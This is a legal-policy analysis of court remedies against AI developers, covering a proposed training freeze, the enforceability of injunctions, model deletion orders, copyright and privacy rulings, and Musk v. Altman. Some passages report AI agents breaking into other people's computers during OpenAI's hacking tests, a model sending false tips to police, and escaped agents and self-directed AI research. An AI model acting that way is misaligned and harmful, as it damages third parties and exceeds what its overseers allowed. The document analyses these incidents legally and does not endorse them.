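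Developers can answer that all of this is speculation. In *Winter*, the plaintiffs wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was not enough and that the plaintiffs had to show it was likely. Plaintiffs would find it hard to meet that test with a 25% chance of harm at no specified date.

The plaintiffs can respond to this by relying on the incidents instead of the forecasts. Agents have already broken into other people's computers, so a judge can find that more intrusions are likely without forming a view on human extinction. However, this makes a freeze harder to justify, because a judge could reduce the risk of intrusions with a narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs would have to prove that no such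 measure would work, and therefore that the companies have no reliable means of control.

A freeze would also leave existing models in use. If a model already on the market can send a false tip to the police, banning more capable models would not stop it from sending another. The nonprofits argue that each new generation will be harder to control, since today's systems are the least capable that the companies will ever have. A ban on more capable systems would therefore mainly prevent future harms, even though the evidence of lawbreaking comes from what existing models have already done.

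An older case shows how judges have handled a request to stop research because of its dangers. In 2008 two plaintiffs in Hawaii asked a federal court to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeal court agreed in 2010, partly because a speculative fear did not give the plaintiffs standing. The case differs from AI in that the collider's physicists had published safety reviews that found no danger, whereas AI developers have themselves warned of catastrophe.

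The other case concerned genetically altered bacteria that scientists at the University of California wanted to spray on potato plants to protect them from frost. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the field test because the National Institutes of Health had approved it without an adequate environmental review. The judge also stopped the agency from approving other such experiments. In 1985 an appeals court upheld the order against the California test but struck down the broader order. The scientists carried out their test in 1987, about three years later than planned.

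This is a closer precedent for the plaintiffs suing AI developers, because it shows that an injunction can delay research for years without proof that the research would cause a disaster. But the judge was enforcing a statute that required federal agencies to study environmental effects first. No federal statute requires a similar review before a private company trains a model, so the plaintiffs have to derive such a duty from much more general law.

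Plaintiffs would also struggle to show that the balance of hardships favors them. If a freeze stopped all of a developer's research during a two-year case, Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year would imply a 36-fold shortfall in efficiency. Rivals' published work would reduce the gap, but a court could not restore the lost time. A judge would also have to consider the patients, scientists and businesses who would wait longer for better models.

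Posting security could be a serious problem for the nonprofits, since California normally requires it from private plaintiffs. When they sued, Anthropic alone was preparing to sell up to about $64 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes. Florida has an advantage because its judges can excuse the state from posting security.

OpenAI's training pause in September affects several parts of the test. The company can say that an order is unnecessary because it has already stopped. Florida can reply that an order would therefore do the company little harm, and that OpenAI could resume at any time. Courts don't usually treat a case as over just because the defendant has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct. By mid-November California was alleging that OpenAI was developing models "drastically more advanced" than those on the market, so the pause gives a judge only limited reassurance.

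Florida also cites OpenAI's support for regulation. The defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", the state writes, like Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens safely. OpenAI replied, according to Walker and Lotz, that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The distinction is fair, because a company that supports rules for the whole industry has not agreed to be the only one bound by them. The nonprofits avoid most of this objection by suing five firms at once, though they have left out developers in China and elsewhere.

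### Standing, free speech and the limits of state courts

Standing is a problem for the nonprofits but probably not for the states. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it shifted resources from other work to address AI risks, which is essentially LASST's theory of standing. California courts accept that theory if the organization did not divert the resources to the lawsuit itself. Federal law is stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group of doctors opposed to an abortion drug could not create standing by spending money to oppose how it was regulated.

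This difference makes a move to federal court less attractive to the defendants. If the nonprofits lacked federal standing, the federal judge would normally have to return the case to state court instead of dismissing it. The companies could still gain some time, as OpenAI did in Florida.

The companies can also argue that an order against training or publishing models violates their right to free speech. US appeals courts have for decades treated computer code as expression, and judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) is an awkward precedent for plaintiffs who rely on nuisance, because the Supreme Court threw out an order that had suppressed a newspaper as a public nuisance.

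The plaintiffs can reply that they object to what agents do to other people's computers, not to what any model says. The government can generally restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to expression if it burdens no more speech than necessary. This reply works best for an order about internal testing, since an agent that breaks into a server is not expressing its developer's opinion. It works less well for a ban on releasing a model, particularly one that a developer wants to publish for others to study. A freeze is therefore too broad under both free-speech law and the ordinary injunction test.

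OpenAI can also argue that a Florida judge would be controlling research at a company based in California. The Florida Attorney General bases the court's authority on the millions of dollars that OpenAI earns each year from users in Florida, and on the policies that its nonprofit parent publishes for ChatGPT. Those facts connect Florida to ChatGPT more clearly than to an experiment on an unreleased model. Florida can answer that a court with authority over a company can order it to act outside the state, and that an escaped agent can attack a computer in Florida from anywhere.

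The Constitution also limits state measures that burden interstate commerce, and the companies can argue that judges in fifty states cannot each decide whether AI research may continue. But the Supreme Court has left states considerable room to regulate. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

The companies would have a stronger argument if Congress had passed a law overriding state rules on AI development. Walker and Lotz noted in September that the federal government had declined to enact guardrails. On September 29, a day after Florida's motion, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Under it, companies are supposed to hire outsiders to check their models' safety and monitor for risks during training and after release. EconoTimes points out that the accord has no mandatory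 timeline or penalty. A voluntary agreement doesn't displace state law, though a judge could see it as a sign that the federal government is dealing with the matter.

The companies' most persuasive objection may be that a freeze is a decision for legislatures. A judge hears from the parties and their experts, while a legislature can hear from anyone, set up an agency and revise the rules as the technology changes. Developers can also point out that legislators have proposed laws to authorize such orders, and that these laws would be less necessary if courts clearly had the power already. California appeals courts have sometimes refused to decide Unfair Competition Law claims that would draw them into complex economic policy.

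But deciding whether a company broke an existing statute is ordinary judicial work, as another California appeal court held in 2010. If a developer's agents violated the anti-hacking law, a judge doesn't need new legislation to stop further violations. The objection is much stronger against a general claim that building more capable AI is "unfair", so a California judge who rules against the companies is more likely to regulate how they test models than to decide how capable the models may become.

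Even a plaintiff who wins an injunction may see no immediate effect, because defendants can ask for a stay, which suspends an order during an appeal. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order to do something new automatically, but an order to stop doing something usually remains in force unless a court intervenes. In 2020, Uber and Lyft got a stay of an injunction that the state had won. They lost the appeal that October, but in November voters approved a ballot measure that exempted them from the employment law at issue, and the injunction never took effect.

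### Writing an order that a court can enforce

A court can hold a company in contempt only if the order made clear enough what it prohibited. "More capable" is unusually hard to enforce because one model may be better than another at mathematics but worse at writing, and the same model can do more if its developer gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem. The nonprofits' use of "systems" apparently covers such improvements, so a company could breach the order without training anything.

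A judge would have to choose a test, and each of the obvious ones leaves a gap.

| Test for "more capable" | What it would allow | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score on any benchmark | Almost no retraining | A minor repair could breach the order |
| A higher score on a combined index | Gains in one skill that losses in another cancel out | The one skill might be hacking |
| Passing a threshold for a dangerous skill, such as hacking | All other progress | The developer may learn the result only after training |
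| More computing power than the last model used | Better data and methods | Some of the best models use relatively little |

A threshold for dangerous skills would match the alleged harm best. It would also be narrower than the nonprofits' request and easier to defend as no broader than necessary. But a developer can't always predict what a model will be able to do, so the judge could require regular tests during training and a halt once the model came close to the threshold. The tests would themselves be dangerous if the developer ran them as OpenAI ran its hacking tests in July.

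An injunction's effect depends as much on the starting point as on the test. Under the nonprofits' proposal, each company's limit would be its own best system on November 12. If that includes internal models, a company with a strong unreleased model could keep improving its public products for months without breaching the order. If only public models count, a company could be in breach on the first day because it already had a better internal model. The limits would also differ between companies, so a developer that was behind could not lawfully catch up with the leader.

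Under Florida's wording, a ban on "new" models would cover even a model smaller and weaker than its predecessor, unless the judge defined the term. The phrase "third-party approved" also does not specify who would approve the guardrails or by what standard. OpenAI could hire a friendly reviewer, or a reviewer who opposed all AI development could reject every plan. If outsiders could veto its plans, OpenAI could also object that the judge had delegated judicial power to a private body.

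OpenAI could argue that the outside safety checks mentioned in the White House accord already satisfy Florida's condition. To prevent that, the judge would have to specify which risks the reviewer must examine, what access the reviewer gets, and what happens if the reviewer finds a problem.

Finding out whether a company has obeyed would be harder still. Outsiders can see a new product the day it appears, but a training run takes place on private computers and looks much like other work. The plaintiffs could ask for sworn statements, records of computing use, test results and employee testimony, but they would have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's alleged response to California's subpoenas suggests that it might not volunteer much. The company itself may not know whether it has obeyed, since by its own account it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

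For these reasons, a ban on release is much easier to enforce than a ban on development, though it would not have prevented the July attack.

### Safety work and research by AI

A workable freeze would need exemptions for safety research and urgent repairs. Some safety work is easy to exempt because it only studies existing models or improves the software that contains and monitors them. Retraining is harder to exempt because it can also make a model more capable. For example, a developer might train a web-browsing model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The model would become safer, but it would also complete more tasks because those instructions would divert it less often. Under a strict reading of the nonprofits' order, the developer could not release the retrained model.

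A court could allow security updates that raise a model's overall score by no more than a small fixed amount, if the developer notifies the plaintiffs first. An emergency exemption could let the developer repair a serious flaw immediately and report it afterwards. A higher limit on score increases would make it easier for the developer to describe ordinary progress as a series of repairs.

Developers would probably also argue that they need more capable models to learn how to control them. The argument has some merit, since some problems may not appear in weaker systems. But an exemption for building such models would allow most of what the ban prohibits. A judge who accepted the argument could allow the research only in isolated facilities, which would make the order similar to the kind California seems to want.

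The nonprofits also propose a ban on AI-directed research. This second order would add little if the main freeze took effect, because nobody could develop more capable systems anyway. It would matter mainly if the judge refused the freeze. Humans could then continue the research but could not hand it over to AI. California's complaint raises the same concern about recursive self-improvement, in which models build the next generation of models.

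The scope of the ban would depend on what "autonomously" meant. The ban would presumably cover an agent that forms a hypothesis, runs the experiment and chooses the next one without human involvement, but probably not a model that writes code that an engineer requests and checks. Much current work falls between these cases. For example, a person might approve fifty experiments in the morning and read a summary at night. Unless the order defined meaningful human direction, a company could claim to comply by having an employee click "approve".

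The effect on research pace could still be large. Suppose that agents working alone let a developer do research twice as fast. Banning such work would halve its speed, and after six months it would be three months behind where it would otherwise have been. The loss would grow as agents took over more of the research. A developer whose staff still directed most experiments would lose little speed at first.

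The second order may still be easier to justify than the first. It restricts the activity that the plaintiffs say will make AI impossible to control, and leaves human research alone. Computer logs would show which experiments agents had started and whether a person had approved them, but not how carefully that person had reviewed them.

### Orders about products

Most of Florida's motion concerns ChatGPT itself, and a judge could grant those parts, which rest on more familiar kinds of evidence, while refusing to limit development. Florida alleges that OpenAI collects children's data in violation of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and lacks adequate measures to keep minors off the service. The state can test compliance from outside, for example by having an investigator open an account as a 12-year-old.

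Other states have focused on similar problems. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Such suits can support age checks, warnings and limits on how the chatbot responds, none of which would require OpenAI to stop training better models.

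Product orders would affect the pace of development mainly through money and engineering time. OpenAI would lose some revenue and future customers if it lost users under 18. Each new model might need extra testing before release. A ban on calling ChatGPT safe or reliable would affect marketing. A ban on first-person language would probably require some retraining, but OpenAI could do that alongside its other work.

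Some of these orders could raise more serious free-speech problems than a limit on testing would. Florida wants a judge to control how a chatbot expresses itself, including its use of "I". OpenAI could challenge a complete ban on minors' use of ChatGPT by citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Florida could cite the Court's 2025 decision to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but most of what ChatGPT produces is not sexual.

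Courts have already issued narrow orders against OpenAI over its products. In February 2026 a federal judge barred it from using the name "cameo" for features of its Sora video generator while a trademark case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could comply by renaming the features.

In April a woman asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) also requested faster disclosure of evidence and a hearing on a preliminary injunction. Three days after the application's date, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain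 Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed almost no burden on the company.

Courts have been more reluctant to grant requests with wider effects. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to stop a range of OpenAI's business activities before trial in Musk's case (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). In Vermont, a man asked a court to block AI software updates because he believed they would destroy four "autonomous presences" he had been in contact with. The court treated an injunction as an extraordinary remedy and required specific facts showing immediate and irreparable injury, in a decision published by the Vermont Judiciary.

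The stalking case shows that a judge may act within days when one identifiable person is in danger and the order concerns a single account and can be obeyed at once. More than two months after Florida filed its request to limit development, no ruling had been reported. In that time, OpenAI had cancelled one model and released another.

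## Orders to delete models or stop using data

A judge who refuses to halt a developer's future work may still order the developer to delete a model it has already built. This remedy, called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, rests on the principle that a company that broke the law to get data should not keep what it made from that data. Narrower orders let the company keep the model but require it to delete the data or stop using it.

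### How model deletion works

The best-known US example is Everalbum, a San Francisco company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default for most users. It also combined millions of their photos with public datasets to develop technology that it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision. The agency's 2021 order set out five steps.

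1. **Identify the unlawful data.** These included photos of people who had closed their accounts, and "face embeddings", strings of numbers that describe a face, which Everalbum had made without consent.
2. **Trace the models.** The order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users.
3. **Delete them.** Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the embeddings and the models.
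4. **Prove it.** The company had to confirm each deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury.
5. **Retrain or give up.** Everalbum could build new models from users' photos only if those users had expressly agreed.

The words "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order would matter a great deal to a frontier developer, which may turn one general-purpose model into several specialized ones and train smaller models to imitate the original's answers. Read literally, those words could cover all of these models because of a single dataset used to train the original. A judge who wanted a narrower order would have to specify which derived models it covers.

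The weakest step in a deletion order is proving that the developer complied. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a company can copy a model's parameters quickly, and that further training can make a copy hard to recognize. An agency that supervises the developer continuously could learn to check compliance, but a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise. An auditor could examine training logs and storage records, but these could not rule out a hidden copy. If the developer has published the model for download, a deletion order cannot recover the copies that other people hold.

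### Why one dataset is hard to remove

Deleting a whole model would be unnecessary if the developer could take out only what the model learned from the unlawful data. The difficulty comes from the way training works. The developer shows the model small batches of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, after each one. In simplified form:

new parameters = old parameters − η × g(old parameters, batch)

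Here g is the gradient, which measures how the model's error on that batch changes with each parameter, and η is a small step size. Because g depends on the old parameters, every batch affects all the steps that follow it. A developer therefore cannot simply subtract a pirated book's contribution, and to remove its influence exactly must repeat the training from the point where the book first appeared. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes the alternative as finding and cancelling every effect an example had, which was mostly not feasible for commercial systems at the time.

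Machine unlearning methods try to approximate, less expensively, the result of retraining a model without the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing particular items from the training data, suppressing outputs that resemble personal information, and suppressing information that the model has inferred. A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a song suppresses an output but leaves in place what the model learned from the song. That may be enough if the legal wrong is the recital, but not if the order is meant to take away what the developer gained from the data.

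Developers can also prepare for deletion before training. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a system of smaller sub-models, each trained on a different part of the data, whose answers the developer averages. If one part of the data is found unlawful, the developer drops the sub-model trained on it. This is quick, but each sub-model learns from less data. A developer that has already trained a single large model also cannot use the method after losing in court.

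Full retraining is expensive but does not necessarily take long. Meta reported that the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of chip time to train. That is about eleven weeks on the roughly 16,000 chips Meta used, and it would cost about $60 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. With 100,000 chips of the same kind, training would take less than two weeks. The developer would also have to find lawful replacement data, repeat its reinforcement learning and safety tests, and delay other work that needed the same chips.

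How much a deletion order slows a developer depends heavily on the model's age. If methods become about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a year-old model with roughly a sixth of the original computing power. Deleting a model that the developer has already replaced would therefore have little effect on the pace of research. Deleting the newest base model, from which the developer is building its next products, would do the most damage, but a lawsuit seldom reaches judgment while a model is still that new.

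### The FTC's orders and its retreat from them

Before Everalbum, the FTC had used a version of this remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. Other companies had kept their algorithms. Google and YouTube, for example, kept the technology they had trained on children's data after a 2019 settlement over that data, according to *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021). Singer and Goodyear also note that the FTC could not seek a civil penalty from Everalbum for a first offense, which made deletion the most severe part of the order.

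Even so, the order probably did the company little harm. Everalbum had closed its photo app, Ever, in August 2020, months before the FTC announced the proposed settlement. The face-recognition business continued under the name Paravision, whose representative said its current model used no data from Ever.

The next prominent case involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC announced in 2022 that the companies had agreed to delete data they had collected from children under 13 without parental permission, destroy any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million. The agency had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithms on the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), so there may have been no algorithms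 to destroy.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a stronger order over its use of face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. It had 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and could not use face recognition in its shops for five years. The ban was probably the more important term, because Rite Aid had bought its systems from outside suppliers and could have bought new ones without it.

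In July 2023 an FTC official called algorithmic disgorgement a "significant part" of the agency's AI strategy, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). The agency's approach changed under President Trump. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service. Rytr had agreed a year earlier not to offer any service for generating customer reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. The FTC had alleged that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any deception. The agency also found that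 the ban burdened innovation without protecting consumers.

The Rytr order restricted a service and did not require the company to destroy a model, so its cancellation does not settle what the FTC thinks of deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador's remarks in March 2026 are a better guide. He said that deleting data and algorithms was "viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options were on the table (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The FTC's settlement with the dating service OkCupid, announced the same day as his remarks, required no deletion, and neither did its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

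The OkCupid case nevertheless led Clarifai, a face-recognition company, to delete data. In 2014 OkCupid had given Clarifai nearly three million user photos without telling the users. Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not say how long it had used the models, which could have been obsolete for years before it deleted them.

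By August 2026 the FTC was concentrating on companies that made false claims about their AI products, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). It can still negotiate a deletion order when a company has deceived people about their data, but developers have less reason to expect one than they did in 2023.

### Copyright orders in the United States

US copyright law explicitly allows a court that finds infringement to order the defendant to destroy the infringing copies, along with the "plates, molds, matrices" and other articles that could reproduce them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that a model might be one of these articles even if it is not itself a copy of the works it was trained on. The paper also calls deletion "exceptionally harsh" because it wastes all the computing power the developer used for training.

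The statute does not require a judge to use this power, and no plaintiff has yet persuaded a US court to use it against a leading model. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models when it sued in December 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' song lyrics while their case continued, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

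The most important US case on training data is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. In June 2025 the judge found that training language models on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he rejected the defense for the millions of books the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and kept in its own general library.

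The parties settled, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Anthropic's main obligations were to pay $1.5 billion and destroy files. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) gives it 30 days from final judgment to destroy the original pirated files and any copies made from them, and to certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers. Anthropic can keep its scanned copies, and it can delay destroying files that it has a legal duty to preserve as evidence. Such duties are a frequent complication because other plaintiffs may need the same files.

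The settlement left Anthropic's models alone for several reasons:

- The judge had found the pirated library unlawful but had accepted training as fair use, so the authors' strongest claim concerned the files.
- Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirated datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, there was no product on the market for the authors to trace back to the files. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic used only internally.
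- The authors gave up their claims over past training on the listed books, including any claim to an injunction, in return for the payment.

The authors released claims about conduct up to August 25, 2025, involving about 482,000 listed works. The release does not cover Claude's outputs, so an author who finds that a model reproduces a listed book can still sue and ask a judge to restrict that model or order its destruction.

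Meta won a similar ruling on training in June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors suing it had presented weak evidence of market harm. In March 2026 the judge let them add a claim that Meta had helped others infringe copyright by uploading parts of books while downloading them. That claim also concerns how Meta got and shared the files, and is unlikely to lead to an order to destroy a Llama model.

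### Copyright orders in Europe

German courts have gone further, finding that a model can itself contain unlawful copies. On November 11, 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, against OpenAI. European law lets developers copy works to analyze text and data. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing training data but held that it did not cover song lyrics the finished model had memorized, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025).

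The judges granted an injunction, disclosure and damages. They acknowledged that training data are hard to remove from a finished model but left it to OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests that OpenAI could use filters, buy licenses, or retrain future versions. A filter would hide the lyrics from users but leave them in the model's parameters, so it might not satisfy an order against storing them.

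The models at issue were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months before the judgment. Even if it had immediately withdrawn both older models from Germany, its research could have continued.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose system generates music. The court ordered Suno to stop copying six songs for training in the United States, stop storing them in its model's parameters, and stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. It applied US copyright law to the American training and rejected Suno's fair-use defense. This was the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can create liability in Germany, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*.

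The order protects only six songs, but it could affect the whole model because Suno cannot simply delete them from it once it is trained. Suno would have to retrain the model without the songs, find a reliable way to remove their influence from it, or withdraw it from Germany. Withdrawal would not satisfy the part of the order that covers training in the United States. The Suno judgment was not yet final, according to GEMA's law firm, RAUE (2026), and OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

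Other European judges may disagree with the Munich court. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. The Munich court, by contrast, compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, which still stores a song, though imperfectly. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) calls the two positions directly contradictory. Under copyright law, courts can much more easily ban a model or order its destruction if it counts as a copy.

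A developer may agree to retire a model in a private settlement before any court orders it to. In November 2025 Suno settled with the record company Warner Music and agreed to introduce licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones as the new ones arrived. Suno could therefore keep serving customers while it built the replacements, which an immediate deletion order would not have allowed.

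### Why no leading model has been destroyed

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a court or regulator ordering the destruction of a leading general-purpose model. The FTC's orders concerned small or specialized systems, and the companies had agreed to them. A face-recognition model may owe most of its value to one collection of photos, but any one plaintiff's works are a tiny share of the trillions of words a frontier model learns from, so a judge can reasonably consider destroying the whole model disproportionate to the wrong.

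Destroying a model would also hurt people who had done nothing unlawful, including businesses that run their products on it. Money or a license can compensate a copyright owner without that harm. Most owners would probably prefer payment, since a destroyed model earns them no royalties. The possibility of destruction still gives them leverage in negotiations, even if they don't want a judge to order it.

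The remedy would be easier to justify against a developer that had few customers and had knowingly built its model mainly from stolen data. Leading developers seldom fit that description, because they use data from many sources, have a great many customers, and can often argue in court that the training itself was lawful.

### Pauses under data-protection law

European privacy regulators have affected AI developers more quickly than copyright courts have. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that regulators could order a developer to erase an unlawfully built model if the order was proportionate and lesser measures would not work. In the best-known cases, however, developers have kept their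 models and paused or given up a particular use of data.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Meta's training on European posts | X's training of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 31, 2023 | June 14, 2024 | August 8, 2024 |
| End | April 28, 2023 | May 27, 2025 | None; permanent from September 4, 2024 |
| Length | Four weeks | About eleven and a half months | Permanent |
| What stopped | Public access to ChatGPT in Italy | A plan to train on public posts by adults in the EU | Use of Europeans' public posts from May 7 to August 1, 2024 |
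| What continued | ChatGPT elsewhere, and OpenAI's research | Meta's training on other data, and its model releases | Grok's development and release |
| Condition for resuming | Better privacy information, objection rights and age checks | Clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical safeguards | None; X gave up these data for good |

Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their information, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in the country. In April the Garante listed the changes the company had to make, including letting people object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore access on April 28, and had until later in the year to introduce full age verification.

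The Garante did not make OpenAI delete or retrain GPT-4, although its objections covered training as well as the chatbot. The order therefore delayed deployment by four weeks in one country and had no visible effect on research. OpenAI could comply quickly because it mainly had to change notices, forms and settings.

Meta's pause lasted much longer and applied to training itself. The company had planned to start training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU on June 26, 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company to wait. Meta announced the pause on June 14. The Irish regulator then asked the European board for the advice that the board published in December.

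Meta began training on European users' data on May 27, 2025, eleven months later than planned. It had given users clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to object, and had added measures to remove identifying details from the data. The regulator also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked. A few days before training began, a German court refused a consumer group's request to block it. Meta had also paused the plan in the UK, but announced in September 2024, after three months, that it would resume. The difference suggests that much of the European delay came from the time regulators took to agree on what the law required.

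The pause deprived Meta of one source of data but did not stop its research. The company released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, both before it could use the European posts. It also postponed its AI assistant in the EU, saying that the product would be second-rate there without local data. In March 2025 it launched a limited version that it had not trained on Europeans' posts, so the data evidently weren't essential to the launch. Meta's other concerns about European regulation may have caused part of the delay.

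The Irish regulator took X to court because the company had used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, before many users knew they could object. At a hearing in Dublin on August 8, 2024, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over the previous three months. It released Grok-2 five days later and made the agreement permanent in September. The agreement covered only posts from those three months, and in April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's wider use of European posts to train Grok.

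## Unwinding a developer's structure or removing its leaders

Unlike orders about data or testing, a structural remedy can replace a developer's owners and executives, which could affect every later decision about what to train and when to release it. The main test so far is *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from their posts. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court has ruled on whether either remedy would be wise.

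### The charitable-trust claim

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Under its certificate of incorporation, it existed for charitable or educational purposes and not "for the private gain of any person". Musk donated about $38 million in the early years and left the board in February 2018. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns, that Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and that in 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and about a quarter of the shares.

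If a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose, the recipient may hold it in a charitable trust, which bars using it for anything else. Musk argued that his donations had created such a trust, and that Altman and Brockman breached it by moving the nonprofit's technology and staff into a business that made insiders rich. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust.

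OpenAI replied that the donations came with no conditions and that Musk himself had discussed a for-profit company in 2017, on the understanding that he would control it. The two sides had never signed an agreement on the terms of the donations. Musk relied on emails and text messages, including one in which Altman wrote that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

### The injunction that Musk did not get

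In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion, among other things. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether the emails had created a trust, so Musk had not shown that he was likely to succeed on that claim.

Her reasoning was more favorable to Musk than the result. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, for purposes of the motion, that a donor in Musk's position had standing to enforce a charitable trust. The judge agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a business. If there was a trust, she saw nothing unfair in temporarily freezing OpenAI's corporate form, provided the case moved quickly. She offered an early trial on the trust claim.

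In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and the judge noted that the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

Some observers expected the approaching trial to slow OpenAI down even without an injunction. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that it was "a pretty big impediment" to moving quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a proposal under which the nonprofit would have given up control, but it was also negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with that decision. The revised deal closed on October 28, 2025, less than eight months after the judge's order. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the meantime, and there is no sign that the dispute over its structure delayed its research.

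### The two structural requests

In January 2026 Musk told the court that he wanted money paid to himself. On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, he instead proposed five orders and disclaimed any personal benefit (Musk, 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*). The one he called most fundamental would unwind the for-profit conversion and restore OpenAI as a public charity. Another would remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. The others concerned repayment of gains and continuing court supervision of OpenAI's founding commitments, including open research.

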